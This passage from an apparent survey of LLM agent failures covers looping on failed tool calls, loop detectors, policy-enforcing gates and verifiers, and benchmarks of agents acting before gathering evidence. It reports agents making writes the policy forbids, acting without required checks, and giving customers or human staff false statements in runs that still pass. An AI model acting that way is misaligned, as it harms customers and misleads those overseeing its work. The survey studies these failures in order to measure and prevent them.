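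These results are compatible with Ray and Goyal's finding that naming alternatives helps, because Gumaan measured the probability of one wrong call in very small models, while Ray and Goyal counted repaired tasks.

Gumaan then ran Qwen2.5-0.5B on 24 tasks under six versions of the harness, with at most six steps per task. A run counts as ending in a loop if the agent repeated an action and reached the step limit.

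| What the harness does after a failure | Tasks solved | Failed calls that repeat an earlier failure | Runs ending in a loop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keeps the call and the error | 42% | 31% | 29% |
| Also tells the model not to repeat failed calls | 58% | 24% | 17% |
| Deletes the failed attempt | 33% | 80% | 67% |
| Replaces the call with a short description of the failure | 33% | 16% | 8% |
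| Keeps the call but blocks the model from writing it again | 42% | 8% | 12% |
| Uses the description and the block together | 33% | 7% | 4% |

Deleting the failed attempt was the worst choice because it restored the history that had led to the mistake. The model always chose the most probable token, so the same history produced the same call. A model that samples its output might make a different call on the second attempt.

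Blocking repeated actions stopped most of the loops but did not help the agent solve more tasks. In 18% of its actions, this model wrote prose where the harness expected a call, and changing how the harness handles failed calls cannot fix that. Telling the agent not to repeat actions raised success by 16 to 17 points, but Gumaan offers no firm explanation for the gain. With only 24 tasks, the instruction's effect on repetition could be due to chance.

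Larger models seem to need different treatment. Within each family that Gumaan tested, the larger model copied less, but the range of sizes is too narrow to predict where the effect disappears. The six much larger models in Kraishan's study sent the same call with the same arguments three times in a row in only 0.8% to 1.8% of runs after a fault. Most of the 7–35B models in the delivery study made the opposite mistake of not repeating calls that would have worked. A harness that discourages repetition would help Gumaan's models but make most of the delivery study's models worse.

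### Wandering and oscillation

An agent can also get stuck even when its action changes at every step. For example, it may walk back and forth between two rooms, or search the same few drawers in a new order. In *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) developed a way to detect this from the actions alone, without first deciding what the best route is.

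Their agents move through a grid of cells, most of which they have not yet seen. Some cells contain subtasks, and a subtask may require the agent to complete others first. A step is useful if it leads towards an unvisited cell, which is exploration, or towards a known subtask that is ready to complete, which is exploitation. Any other step is an error. The researchers count it as an exploration error if the agent needed to explore, as an exploitation error if it needed to complete a known subtask, and as both if either would have been useful.

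Distance alone cannot detect oscillation. Suppose an agent stands in a corridor with an unvisited cell at each end. Every step to the left brings it closer to one of them and every step to the right brings it closer to the other, so an agent that paces back and forth always seems to be approaching something. Park and colleagues therefore add a "stale score", which they reset whenever the agent enters a new cell or completes a subtask:

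$$S = (|E| - |V| + 1) + \sum_{e \in E} \max(m(e) - 2,\, 0) + \sum_{v \in V} \max(m(v) - 2,\, 0).$$

*V* is the set of cells visited since the last progress, *E* is the set of connections between cells that the agent has used, and *m* counts how often it has used each one. The first part grows when the agent walks in a circle through known cells. The sums grow when it uses a connection or visits a cell more than twice. A step that raises *S* is an error.

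The allowance of two permits ordinary backtracking, because an agent that explores a dead end has to walk the same path in and out. In the corridor, stepping from one cell to the next and back leaves *S* at 0. Crossing the same connection a third time raises *S* to 1, so the oscillation counts as an error from that step on.

Across the 13 models tested, the logarithm of the exploration error accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success, and the logarithm of the exploitation error for 0.6%. This difference is partly a result of the design, since an agent cannot complete subtasks it has not found. Exploration would probably matter less in an airline database, where the agent can look up a booking as soon as it has the number.

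Failures to gather information are also common in other environments. *Aegis* (2025), a study of how agents fail in file systems, medical records and similar settings, attributes 27% to 30% of three OpenAI models' failures to this problem. For example, agents were often wrong about which folder they were in and then carried out file operations in the wrong place.

Training may contribute to the problem. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) let agents explore ALFWorld and two other text environments without a task, then measured what share of the important places, objects and states they found. Qwen3-4B found 28.5% on average, but 18.8% after reinforcement learning that rewarded completing tasks. Such training rewards the shortest path to a familiar goal, which helps little when the agent does not know where things are.

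A written record of its search helps an agent. Park and colleagues gave two models an explicit list of the cells they had seen, the cells still open and the state of each subtask. Success rose from 63.0% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 and from 51.9% to 88.9% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The models could have worked out everything in the list from their own history. Prompting GPT-4.1 to prioritise exploration raised its success from 63% to 80%, while prompting it to prioritise known subtasks lowered it to 50%.

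### Loop detectors

A loop detector is a program in the harness that compares recent steps and intervenes when they repeat. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, the layer containing one accounted for most of the difference between success and failure on ALFWorld. Without a detector, a looping agent continues until it reaches the step limit, which also ends many runs that are not loops. In Kraishan's benchmark, which allows 15 tool calls, 23% of runs without a fault ended at the limit, compared with 25% to 32% of runs with a fault.

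The simplest loop detector flags identical calls, and it would rarely have fired in Kraishan's runs. A detector that flags three calls in a row to the same tool would have fired in 12.5% to 22.2% of the runs with a fault, at least nine times as often. But most of those agents had changed the arguments between calls, which is the right response to a fixable error. The looser detector would therefore catch more loops but also interrupt many agents while they were correcting an error.

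Even identical calls can be useful. In WebShop, a shopper who pages through search results repeats the same command and sees new products each time. A detector can allow for this by comparing responses as well as calls. This test is still too strict for transient errors, because the agent may receive the same message twice before the service recovers. Google's Agent Development Kit, a framework for building agents, has a plug-in that retries a failed tool up to three times, and a detector that steps in after the second identical failure would interrupt those retries. Gumaan's block on failed calls did no harm in an office where a wrong call never becomes right, but it would also prevent recovery from every temporary fault in ToolMaze.

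Repeating an action also makes sense if the result varies. *Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026) had five models search for the best candidate in simulated laboratory tests with noisy measurements. A high reading may come from a good candidate or from luck, so an agent should test promising candidates again. Three of the models spent most of their budget on such repeats, while another relied too heavily on single readings. In a deterministic environment, reading an unchanged record again gives no new information.

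A harness with access to the environment could compare its complete states and flag any return to an earlier one. This would catch an agent moving back and forth between two rooms, but it would also flag one that opens a drawer, finds it empty and closes it again, even though that agent has learned that the spatula isn't there. A better detector checks whether the agent has seen or completed anything new since it was last in that state, as the stale score does for cells on a map.

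The detector must also trigger a useful response. Ending the run saves steps but gives up on the task, and blocking the repeated call did not help Gumaan's agent solve more tasks. Karim and Keon gave their models a list of untested candidates. The models that had retested the same candidates too often then did so less, and on real protein data two of them chose much better candidates. For an ALFWorld agent stuck at one cabinet, the equivalent would be a list of the cabinets and drawers it has not opened.

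## Written policies that the tools do not enforce

When an agent breaks a rule in the written policy, the tool may still carry out the call and report success, so the agent gets no error message to respond to.

### One forbidden cancellation and two kinds of tool

Suppose a customer asks to cancel an uninsured economy booking that meets none of the airline's four conditions for cancellation, but the agent overlooks this and calls `cancel_reservation`. The tool checks only that the reservation exists, then sets its status to "cancelled".

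*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) contrasts this with the retail tool for cancelling orders, which first checks that the order is still pending and the reason is valid. The tool is self-enforcing because it returns an error and changes nothing if either check fails. The table compares the airline's tool with an imagined version that checks the four conditions itself.

| | Permissive tool | Self-enforcing tool |
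| --- | --- | --- |
| Response | the booking, with the status "cancelled" | an error that names the unmet conditions |
| Database | wrong | unchanged |
| What the agent can still do | little, as it has no tool to restore the booking | explain the refusal or look for a permitted alternative |

The permissive tool leaves a silent wrong state, meaning one that is wrong although no tool reported an error. In the agent's record, the tool's response looks just like the one in Mia Li's run, where the cancellation was allowed. The record may well contain the booking date, cabin class and insurance status, so a careful reader could find the violation. But the agent has already misapplied the rule to those facts, and nothing prompts it to check again. An operator cannot simply rerun the bad cases, because nothing identifies them.

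Reddy and colleagues ran GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, on the airline tasks of τ²-bench. They classified 78% of the failures as silent wrong states. Their definition includes runs in which the agent booked the wrong flight or left out a required change, so broken policy rules account for a smaller share.

A tool may enforce only some of the policy's rules. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) tested a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's open model Gemma 4 on the airline and retail tasks and checked its write calls against hand-coded versions of the policy rules. In the airline domain, 66.3% of the writes broke a rule, compared with 30.8% in retail, where the tools check much more. The most common violation in both domains was making a change without the customer's explicit yes, which the retail tools do not check for.

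### Four gates

A gate is a fixed program that checks a proposed write call before the tool runs:

$$g(\text{tool}, \text{arguments}, \text{state}) \in \{\text{allow}, \text{reject}\}.$$

Reddy and colleagues' gates only read the state. They use no language model and have no access to the gold answers. For the cancellation above, the gate looks up the reservation, finds that it meets none of the conditions, and rejects the call before the tool runs. The agent receives the reason for the rejection instead of the tool's response. If a gate crashes, the harness lets the call through.

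The researchers wrote four gates for the airline domain. The table includes audit results pooled over several runs. The audit counted a rejection as correct if the benchmark's gold action sequence also omits the write.

| Gate | What it rejects | Rejections | Correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `cancellation_eligibility` | cancelling a booking that fails the rules on fare, timing, insurance or flown segments | 161 | 100% |
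| `must_read_before_write` | changing a record that the agent has not looked up in this session | 90 | 78% |
| `baggage_allowance` | baggage changes that misprice free bags or remove bags against the policy | 42 | 5% |
| `passenger_count` | changing the number of passengers in a booking | 9 | 100% |

Because of the gates, Reddy and colleagues also had to remove rejected calls from the record before scoring. The benchmark's evaluator replays the recorded calls in a fresh environment that has no gates. If a rejected cancellation were still in the record, the replay would carry it out, and the evaluator would score a database that never existed in the actual run.

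### How much the gates helped

GPT-4o-mini attempted each of the 50 tasks five times. It succeeded in 29.6% of runs without the gates and 42.0% with them, a gain of 12.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 21.2). The share of tasks it solved in all five runs rose from 8% to 26%. In a replication with 15 new random seeds, success rose from 30.8% to 43.1%, so the gain is unlikely to come from a lucky set of runs. However, the replication used the same tasks, so it does not show how the gates would perform on new ones.

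A gate can change a run only by rejecting a call. At least one gate fired on 26 of the 50 tasks, and success on those rose by 19.2 points, from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24 tasks it rose by 5.0 points. Weighting each change by its share of the tasks gives the total:

$$\frac{26}{50} \times 19.2 + \frac{24}{50} \times 5.0 = 10.0 + 2.4 = 12.4.$$

The gates cannot have caused the 2.4 points from tasks on which they never fired, so about 10 points is a better estimate of their effect.

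GPT-5.2, a much stronger model from December 2025, also attempted forbidden writes. With the same gates, its success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%. The confidence interval for this gain is 0.4 to 20.8 points, and nobody has replicated the result. The gain also came from the tasks where gates fired, on which the success rate rose by 33.3 points, while it fell by 2.5 points on the others.

Reddy and colleagues credit nearly all of GPT-4o-mini's improvement to the cancellation gate. It made more rejections than the other three gates combined, and all of its rejections were correct. When they removed gates one at a time from a larger set of five, success fell only without the cancellation gate, and by just 2 points. Removing the equally accurate passenger gate raised success by 4 points. Differences this small could easily be chance, so the audit of rejections supports their conclusion better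 than the removal test does.

The baggage gate was wrong 40 times out of 42, blocking changes that the agent was supposed to make. Because the gate is deterministic, it makes the same error every time it gets the same input.

Reddy and colleagues ran two control experiments in which they expected gates to have no benefit. In the first, on eight retail tasks, the gates mostly duplicated the tools' own checks. The success rate fell from 62.5% to 57.8% with the gates, a difference within the range of chance, and much of the drop came from a bug that blocked corrected retries. The second used 200 tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark whose tools generally return an error for a bad call. The gate never fired, so the difference between the scores of 52.5% without it and 51.0% with it gives an idea of how much scores vary by chance.

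The benefit also depends on how likely the agent is to break a rule during a task. On eight airline tasks selected for such violations, the gain was 30 points. In one of them, the customer gives false information to get a cancellation. Agents with the gates solved this task in all 16 runs, while agents without them solved it in at most one of 16. The cancellation gate reads the booking time from the database, so the customer's claims do not affect its decision.

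### Compiling a policy into guards

Someone has to write each gate and keep it up to date with the policy. *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, 2025) describes ToolGuard, a system that automates this. A language model links each passage of the policy to the tools it governs and invents examples of permitted and forbidden requests. For cancellations, the examples include a permitted request to cancel an economy booking made 18 hours ago and a forbidden request to cancel an uninsured booking made 36 hours ago. A model then turns the examples into tests and rewrites the guard code until the code passes them or the model runs out of attempts.

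The best guards passed an average of 82% of the handwritten tests, or 75% when a model had also linked the policy to the tools. They still raised the success rate from 45.0% to 68.5%, and pass^10 from 22.7% to 50.0%, on the 22 airline tasks in which the customer asks for something the policy forbids. Showing the agent the whole policy again before each action raised pass^10 only to 27.3%.

Those 22 tasks favour guards, because refusing too much does little harm when the right answer is a refusal. *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) tested ToolGuard on all 50 airline tasks of τ²-bench. GPT-5.4's pass^4 rose from 46% to 52%, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 72% to 58% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 48% to 44%. Of the 26 tasks that require a permitted write, Sonnet solved 13 in all four runs without the guards and only 5 with them. A guard that blocks legitimate changes does more harm to a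 model that already follows the policy fairly well.

Yu and colleagues examined how compiled rules go wrong. In their system, NOMOS, a language model proposes rules built from a fixed list of conditions, and a program checks whether each rule can work at all. The program found structural defects in 37% of the 79 rules proposed for the airline. One rule proposed for retail was meant to make the agent authenticate the customer before doing anything else, but it blocked every tool, including the two that perform the authentication, so no conversation could have got past the first step.

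Structural checks cannot detect a rule with the wrong meaning. In the telecom domain, the policy requires the agent to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request, but the compiled rule forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, the only time they make sense. Yu and colleagues found the error by replaying the rule over runs recorded without gates. It would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in the successful runs.

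Another error remained after the replay. The airline's policy forbids changing basic economy flights but allows a cabin upgrade that keeps the same flights. The compiled rule blocked both. The hand-written rules that the researchers used to measure violations contained the same mistake, so comparing the two sets of rules could not reveal it.

With the finished gates, the share of Gemma's airline writes that broke a measured rule fell from 66.3% to 2.6%. The agent also made 116 writes instead of 353. Its success rate rose from 39.2% to 47.6%, though the confidence interval for this gain includes zero. In retail, violations fell from 30.8% to 6.9% with no significant change in success. About half of the remaining retail violations concerned two clauses for which the compiler had produced no rule. An operator gets no warning of such a gap, because a missing rule never rejects anything.

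### Protecting the write steps

Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*, asked whether mistakes in write calls matter more than mistakes in read calls. Write calls make up only 14% to 18% of an agent's steps in τ-bench. For each run, the researchers counted how many more or fewer writes and reads it contained than a successful reference run, then fitted a logistic regression:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{success})}{P(\text{failure})} = \beta_0 + \beta_w d_w + \beta_r d_r,$$

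where *d_w* and *d_r* are the differences in the numbers of writes and reads. Each additional write of difference multiplies the odds of success by *e* to the power β_w. For GPT-5 on airline tasks, β_w was −2.02, a factor of 0.13. A run with a 75% chance of success, or odds of 3 to 1, would drop to odds of 0.39 to 1, or 28%.

Across three models, each additional missing or surplus write cut the odds of success by 87% to 96% on airline tasks and by 55% to 92% on retail tasks. For reads, the reduction was 1% to 19%. Part of this difference comes from the scoring, because the checker compares databases and does not penalize surplus reads. The regression also cannot trace a bad write to its origin, which may be an earlier read, as when an agent looks up the wrong booking and then cancels it.

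Even so, a write is the last point at which a harness can prevent the damage. Before each write, SABER has an auxiliary model describe the proposed call in plain language and ask the customer to confirm it. The auxiliary model also inserts a short reminder of the relevant rules and trims the conversation history to its most relevant parts. In one example, a customer wants to change a basic economy flight, which the policy forbids, and the agent prepares to cancel the booking instead. When asked to confirm, the customer decides to keep the booking unchanged.

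On a corrected version of the airline tasks, Qwen3-235B-Thinking's success rate was 58.0% without SABER, 68.0% with the reminders, 68.7% with the confirmations and 78.7% with both. On the corrected retail tasks, its success rate was 66.9% without SABER, more than 80% with either the reminders or the confirmations alone, and 77.7% with both. GPT-5 gained 3.1 points on the corrected airline tasks and 1.6 on the corrected retail tasks.

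SABER's reminders helped, which seems to conflict with Zwerdling and colleagues' finding that repeating the policy hardly helped. SABER's reminder is a short summary that appears just before a write, so it may be easier to use than the full document, but the two studies also used different models and tasks.

Asking customers to confirm a change protects them from changes they do not want, but it does not stop cancellations that the airline's policy forbids, because a customer who wants one will say yes.

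### Checking the conversation and the workflow

By Kang and colleagues' count, 29 of the airline's 43 requirements depend on the conversation or on earlier tool results. A guard that sees only the proposed call cannot check them, because a booking call looks the same whether or not the customer agreed to it. They put a number on this loss. Let *A* be the call, *H* the history before it, and *Y* equal 1 if the call complies with the policy and 0 otherwise. Let *p* be the probability that *Y* = 1 given both *H* and *A*. If the guard gives each call a score *g*(*A*) between 0 and 1, its smallest possible mean squared error is

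$$\min_g \mathbb{E}\big[(Y - g(A))^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[p(1-p)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(p \mid A)\big].$$

The term with *p*(1 − *p*) is the uncertainty that remains even with the full history. The variance term is the uncertainty added by not seeing the history. Suppose the customer agreed in half of the cases that lead to the same booking call, and agreement alone determines whether the call complies. Then *p* is always 0 or 1, the first term is 0, and the variance term is 1/4. The guard can do no better than score every such call at one half.

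Kang and colleagues' system, PolicyGuard, has a language model read the whole conversation before each write and check the call against the policy and a list of requirements for that tool. If something is missing, PolicyGuard blocks the call and sends the agent instructions for the next step. It raised pass^4 on the airline tasks by 12 points for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and by 6 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers also tested a simpler version without the list. In the 104 runs that required a permitted write, the agent succeeded 26% of the time when this version had access to the dialogue and never when it did not.

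A fixed program can also use the conversation. The gates in NOMOS record the customer's confirmations and allow one write for each. Yu and colleagues also built a verifier similar to PolicyGuard. Task success did not differ significantly between the verifier and the gates, but runs with the verifier took 74% longer.

Checks on write calls are of little use for John Smith's phone, because the customer makes the repairs and the agent may never make a write call. *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) therefore checks the agent's progress after every customer message. Before deployment, a language model turns the policy into a graph of steps, such as identifying the customer, running a diagnosis and authorising a change. During the conversation, a verifier model follows the graph from the last recorded step to the first unmet requirement and gives the agent an instruction for it. Ordinary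 code stores the agent's position in the graph between turns.

The table shows GPT-5.4's pass^4 on τ²-bench with each system, in percent.

| System | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No added check | 46.0 | 59.6 | 19.3 |
| ToolGuard | 52.0 | not tested | not tested |
| PolicyGuard | 58.0 | 60.5 | 20.2 |
| PolicyGuide | 62.0 | 61.4 | 61.4 |

PolicyGuide's large gain is in telecom, where more than half of the policy's requirements concern the order of steps, compared with about 5% in the airline domain. The graph alone did not help much. On a 40-task telecom set, pass^4 was 25.0% with no added check and 32.5% when the agent had the graph in its prompt. A verifier reached 35.0% with the policy text but no graph, and 67.5% with the graph.

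Unlike a gate, PolicyGuide can't guarantee that it will block every unauthorised write. It intercepts the first one after a customer's message, but if the agent ignores the correction and immediately repeats the call, the write goes through. The verifier can also misjudge a step, and it adds about $0.40 to each conversation's cost.

### What a gate cannot decide

Some rules depend on facts that no database contains. A gate can look up whether a customer has travel insurance, but not whether it covers the reason for cancelling, because only the customer can supply that reason. A language model can read the customer's claim and judge whether illness is a covered reason, but like the gate, it can't verify that the customer is ill.

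When a policy is vague, whoever writes the gate has to choose an interpretation. For example, if the agent lists two changes and the customer says yes once, the policy doesn't specify whether that yes covers both. Yu and colleagues' figure of 66.3% is based on requiring a separate yes for each write. If one yes covers everything the agent listed, the figure falls to 36.8%. A gate applies its author's interpretation consistently, even if the airline intended a different one.

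A gate also cannot detect when the agent wrongly does nothing. If the agent had refused Mia Li's cancellation, which the policy allowed, there would have been no write call for the gate to check. Zwerdling and colleagues name this as a limitation of ToolGuard.

After a correct rejection, the agent still has to find a way to finish the task. In one of Reddy and colleagues' tasks, GPT-4o-mini failed all five runs because it kept triggering the gates' rejections instead of finding a permitted plan. The wording of the rejection may matter. Kang and colleagues found that ToolGuard's fixed error messages led to blind retries, while PolicyGuard's specific instructions usually let the agent correct itself in one turn. On tasks that required a write, ToolGuard added 5.8 turns to GPT-5.4's average conversation and PolicyGuard added 3.8.

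Reddy and colleagues' gates also give a reason for each rejection, so some of the 12.4-point gain may come from the explanations rather than the blocking. The researchers did not test a gate that rejects without explaining.

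## Correct end states reached without the required checks

An agent can skip a check that the written policy requires and still leave the database in the correct state if the facts it didn't look up happen to permit the change.

### A refund that happened to be right

Suppose a customer's account shows two charges of $49.99, C1 and C2, and the customer asks for a refund of C2 as a duplicate. The rules allow this if C2 is a duplicate, is still eligible for a refund, and is for the requested amount. The agent looks up C1 instead of C2, sees $49.99, and refunds that amount on C2. C2 happens to be an eligible duplicate, so the final database is correct and an end-state checker passes the run.

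But the agent never read the record of C2. If C2 had been a second purchase at the same price, the agent would have seen the same history and wrongly made the same refund. After a lost payment response, an agent may have no way to tell two such situations apart, but here one read call would have been enough.

Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, use a similar refund to define when evidence supports an action. Let *R*(*a*) be the set of facts that the agent must establish before it takes action *a*. Then

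$$\text{Supported}(a) \iff \text{every } r \in R(a) \text{ is established before } a.$$

A fact is established only if the task description or an earlier observation supports it for the right object in its current state. The amount of C1 is therefore not evidence of the amount of C2, even though the two are equal. The definition covers only what the agent had observed, so it cannot show whether the model used those observations in its decision.

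Later actions and refusals also need evidence. If the refund returns the identifier R42 and the agent must quote it to the customer, the identifier has to come from that refund and not from another one. An agent that refuses a request before looking anything up has not established a reason to refuse.

### SafeActBench

SafeActBench (Lin et al., October 2026) has 656 cases in five protocols, drawn from customer service, engineering, law and finance, research assistance, smart homes and healthcare.

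| Protocol | Cases | What the agent must do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Static judgement | 86 | decide whether a proposed action should be allowed, blocked or deferred |
| Investigated non-action | 175 | complete the required investigation and change nothing |
| Single action | 131 | establish the evidence, then make one correct write call |
| Linear workflow | 132 | make several writes in sequence, using the results of earlier ones |
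| Branching workflow | 132 | make several writes in any order that respects their dependencies |

The evaluator is a deterministic program. It keeps a ledger of what each observation established about which object, then checks every write call against the ledger. Agents can gather the evidence by any valid route, which takes about six or seven read calls on average.

Five models attempted each case three times in each of two harnesses. One harness was the model's own product, such as Claude Code for Claude Opus 5, and the other was a shared harness built with the evaluation software Inspect. The table gives percentages. The "Acted too early" column covers single-action runs in which the agent attempted a write, and shows how often it did so before completing the investigation. The last column is the success rate when the agent completed the investigation before its first attempt.

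| Model and harness | Static judgement | Single action | Acted too early | Success with complete evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 97.7 | 60.3 | 38.8 | 100.0 |
| Claude Opus 5, Inspect | 96.5 | 54.2 | 43.2 | 100.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 96.5 | 52.7 | 45.8 | 97.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Inspect | 94.2 | 47.3 | 50.4 | 95.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DeepSeek Harness | 96.5 | 61.1 | 38.9 | 100.0 |
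| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Inspect | 83.7 | 49.6 | 39.1 | 83.3 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, Qwen Code | 91.9 | 58.8 | 37.3 | 97.5 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, Inspect | 94.2 | 60.3 | 37.0 | 98.8 |
| GLM-5.2, ZCode | 97.7 | 32.1 | 66.9 | 97.7 |
| GLM-5.2, Inspect | 77.9 | 31.3 | 46.3 | 93.2 |

Most configurations judged more than 90% of the proposed actions correctly but completed only 31% to 61% of the single-action tasks. Most failures came from acting before they had the evidence, which happened in 37.0% to 66.9% of the runs with an attempted write, and they rarely failed once they had it.

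The static and single-action protocols use different cases, so Lin and colleagues also ran three configurations on the same 100 single-action cases in both forms. The models judged 95% to 99% of the actions correctly when given the evidence and the proposed action, but completed only 28% to 52% of the tasks on their own.

A further test supplied the proposed action in both forms and balanced the three possible answers. Of the six configurations that finished every run, five scored 5 to 22 points higher on the static form and one scored 10 points lower. These gaps are much smaller, perhaps because the agents no longer had to construct the action and because the scoring counted a correct decision even if the agent had not finished investigating.

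### What the harness changed

Lin and colleagues used the 570 cases outside the static protocol for the harness comparison. The table shows success rates in percent and the differences in percentage points with 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Associated harness | Inspect | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 62.6 | 58.4 | +4.2 (−0.7 to 9.1) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.7 | 56.0 | +4.7 (0.0 to 9.5) |
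| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 57.9 | 53.5 | +4.4 (1.1 to 7.9) |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 62.1 | 59.3 | +2.8 (−1.2 to 6.8) |
| GLM-5.2 | 28.6 | 35.4 | −6.8 (−11.2 to −2.5) |

Only the DeepSeek and GLM differences are clearly distinguishable from zero, and they point in opposite directions. Similar totals can also hide different behaviour. The success rate on single actions is approximately a product of three factors:

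$$P(\text{success}) \approx P(\text{acts}) \times (1 - P(\text{too early} \mid \text{acts})) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{complete evidence}).$$

For GLM-5.2 this gives 0.99 × 0.33 × 0.98 = 0.32 under ZCode and 0.63 × 0.54 × 0.93 = 0.32 under Inspect. The agent nearly always acted with ZCode, usually too soon, whereas with Inspect it often didn't act. The difference matters to an operator because an agent that does nothing leaves the data intact.

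Lin and colleagues also tried two additions to the harness that organise the evidence before the agent submits an action. The first, which also collects evidence automatically in the workflow protocols, raised overall success in all ten configurations. GLM-5.2 under ZCode gained 16.2 points, but no other configuration gained more than six. The second lets the agent choose its own queries. With it, GPT-5.6 Sol under Codex rose from 52.7% to 74.0% on single actions but fell from 64.4% to 32.6% on branching workflows, partly because more runs failed to finish.

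### Acting when the decisive record is missing

An agent that acts too early has missed evidence it could have found. In another experiment, Lin and colleagues made one decisive record unavailable in 43 single-action cases, so no search could have found enough evidence to justify the action. They tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-Flash in their associated harnesses.

When the record was missing, the agents acted less often than when it was available, by 37 to 45 percentage points, but they still acted in 46.5% to 53.5% of runs. In 65 of the 66 runs with an action, the agent had called the tool that normally returns the record. However, some of these agents may not have requested that exact record or noticed that it was missing before they acted.

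An explicit warning that missing evidence does not imply safety had no clear effect. Unexpectedly, the agents were much less likely to act when the requester falsely claimed that somebody had already checked the record and found it satisfactory. They acted in only 6, 10 and 6 of the 43 cases. The claim may have drawn their attention to a record they could not find.

### Skipped policy checks in the airline domain

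*Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) counts near-misses on a corrected version of τ²-bench's airline tasks. A near-miss is a run that reaches the correct final state although the agent made a write call without the lookups needed to check the policy. In the paper's example, a customer says they booked this morning and wants to cancel, and the agent cancels without looking up the booking time. SafeActBench's early-action rate does not show how many early actions were right by luck.

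The program that detects near-misses reuses the guard code that ToolGuard compiles from the policy. For each write call in a finished run, it executes the guard and records what information the guard reads. It then searches the calls before that write for the same read call or another that returns the same information. For example, an agent can confirm that a flight is available by requesting its status or by searching for available flights on the route. If the program finds no read call that returns the information, it reports a near-miss.

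Across six models with 200 runs each, near-misses occurred in 8% to 17% of the runs that contained a write call. GPT-5-chat had the highest rate, at 17 of 98 such runs. These totals include failed runs, so the rate among successful runs with a write call must be higher. The most common near-miss was changing a flight without confirming that the new flight was available. The researchers had added the flight-status tool to the benchmark, so the result partly reflects a check that the original tools supported less directly.

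*POLICYGUIDE* applied a similar test to each write call in successful runs. With no added check, 25.4% of the airline writes and 47.6% of the retail writes lacked a required read. PolicyGuard raised the airline share to 32.5% and left the retail share nearly unchanged at 47.3%, while PolicyGuide reduced the shares to 15.6% and 34.7%. A verifier can therefore raise the success rate without making agents perform the required reads more reliably. The gate that Reddy and colleagues wrote addresses skipped reads directly by requiring a read before a write.

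### Corrupt success on τ-bench

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, use a broader standard that includes what the agent tells the customer. They call a success corrupt if the run earns full marks but violates at least one of six requirements:

- the agent's actions follow the policy;
- its statements about the policy are accurate;
- it did what it claims to have done;
- the data it reports match the tools' responses;
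- it respects the customer's stated wishes;
- it answers the customer's questions.

The stricter score multiplies the benchmark's result (0 or 1) by six other values, each also 0 or 1, so a single violation makes the score 0. The table shows percentage success rates on both scores.

| Model | Retail, original | Retail, stricter | Airline, original | Airline, stricter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
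| GPT-5 | 79 | 58 | 60 | 44 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61 | 27 | 48 | 30 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68 | 16 | 40 | 9 |

Between 27% and 78% of the original successes were corrupt, depending on the model and domain. In retail, Mistral ranks above Kimi on the original score but below it on the stricter one, and GPT-5's pass^4 falls from 58% to 24%.

These figures are much higher than the near-miss rates partly because many of the violations are false statements rather than skipped checks. In one airline run, a customer, Mei Brown, falsely claims to be a Gold member. GPT-5 looks up the profile, which lists the membership as "regular", but transfers the call with a summary that describes the customer as a Gold member. The run passes because the database is unchanged, as it should be. In another run, Kimi makes the correct flight change but tells the customer that the flight leaves at 5 p.m., even though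 it had the correct time of 11 p.m.

Actions that violate policy account for 24% to 35% of the errors in the corrupt successes on airline tasks. Besides missing checks, this category also includes other errors, such as needless transfers to a human.

### Deriving the checks from a manual

Requirements like SafeActBench's take people a long time to write. *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) automates most of this work. A language model uses part of a manual to write a task with concrete facts, then a set of checks on the agent's sequence of tool calls. In one task, the requested monitor is in stock, so the agent must check the inventory before assigning a warehouse worker to fetch it, and must not create a purchase order.

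The model may misread the manual, so MANTRA also has it write a second, independent description of the rules. This one is a world model, which gives the conditions under which each tool may run and what the tool changes. A logic solver, a program that searches for a way to satisfy a set of conditions at once, then compares the two. It first looks for a sequence of up to 16 calls that passes every check but violates the world model, which suggests that a check is missing. It then looks for checks that are too strict. With *W* for the world model and *c₁*, *c₂*, … for the checks, it tests for each check *c_j* whether some sequence satisfies

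$$W \land \bigwedge_{k \ne j} c_k \land \neg c_j.$$

The world model permits such a sequence, and only *c_j* rejects it. A language model then decides whether to remove that check. Of 703 generated tasks, 285 remained after this process and a final human inspection. The inspectors found no task in which the checks and the world model contained the same invented rule.

Six small and mid-sized models attempted each task five times and failed 10,895 checks in total. In 58% of these failures, the agent never made a required call with the right arguments. In another 18%, it never made a call that had to come before or after another call. Missing calls thus account for 76% of failures, while forbidden calls account for 20% and calls in the wrong order for 2%. The tools agents most often failed to call were mainly lookups, such as those for item details and inventory.

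Anand and colleagues suggest that Qwen3.6-36B did best in the airline and retail domains because it never called a write tool before its first read. That can't be the whole explanation, since Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemma 4 also never wrote before reading in retail, yet passed fewer than 30% of attempts there. The number of read calls may matter more. In successful retail attempts, Qwen3.6-36B averaged 4.1, while the other models averaged 1.8 to 2.6.

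### Checks computed by program and checks judged by a model

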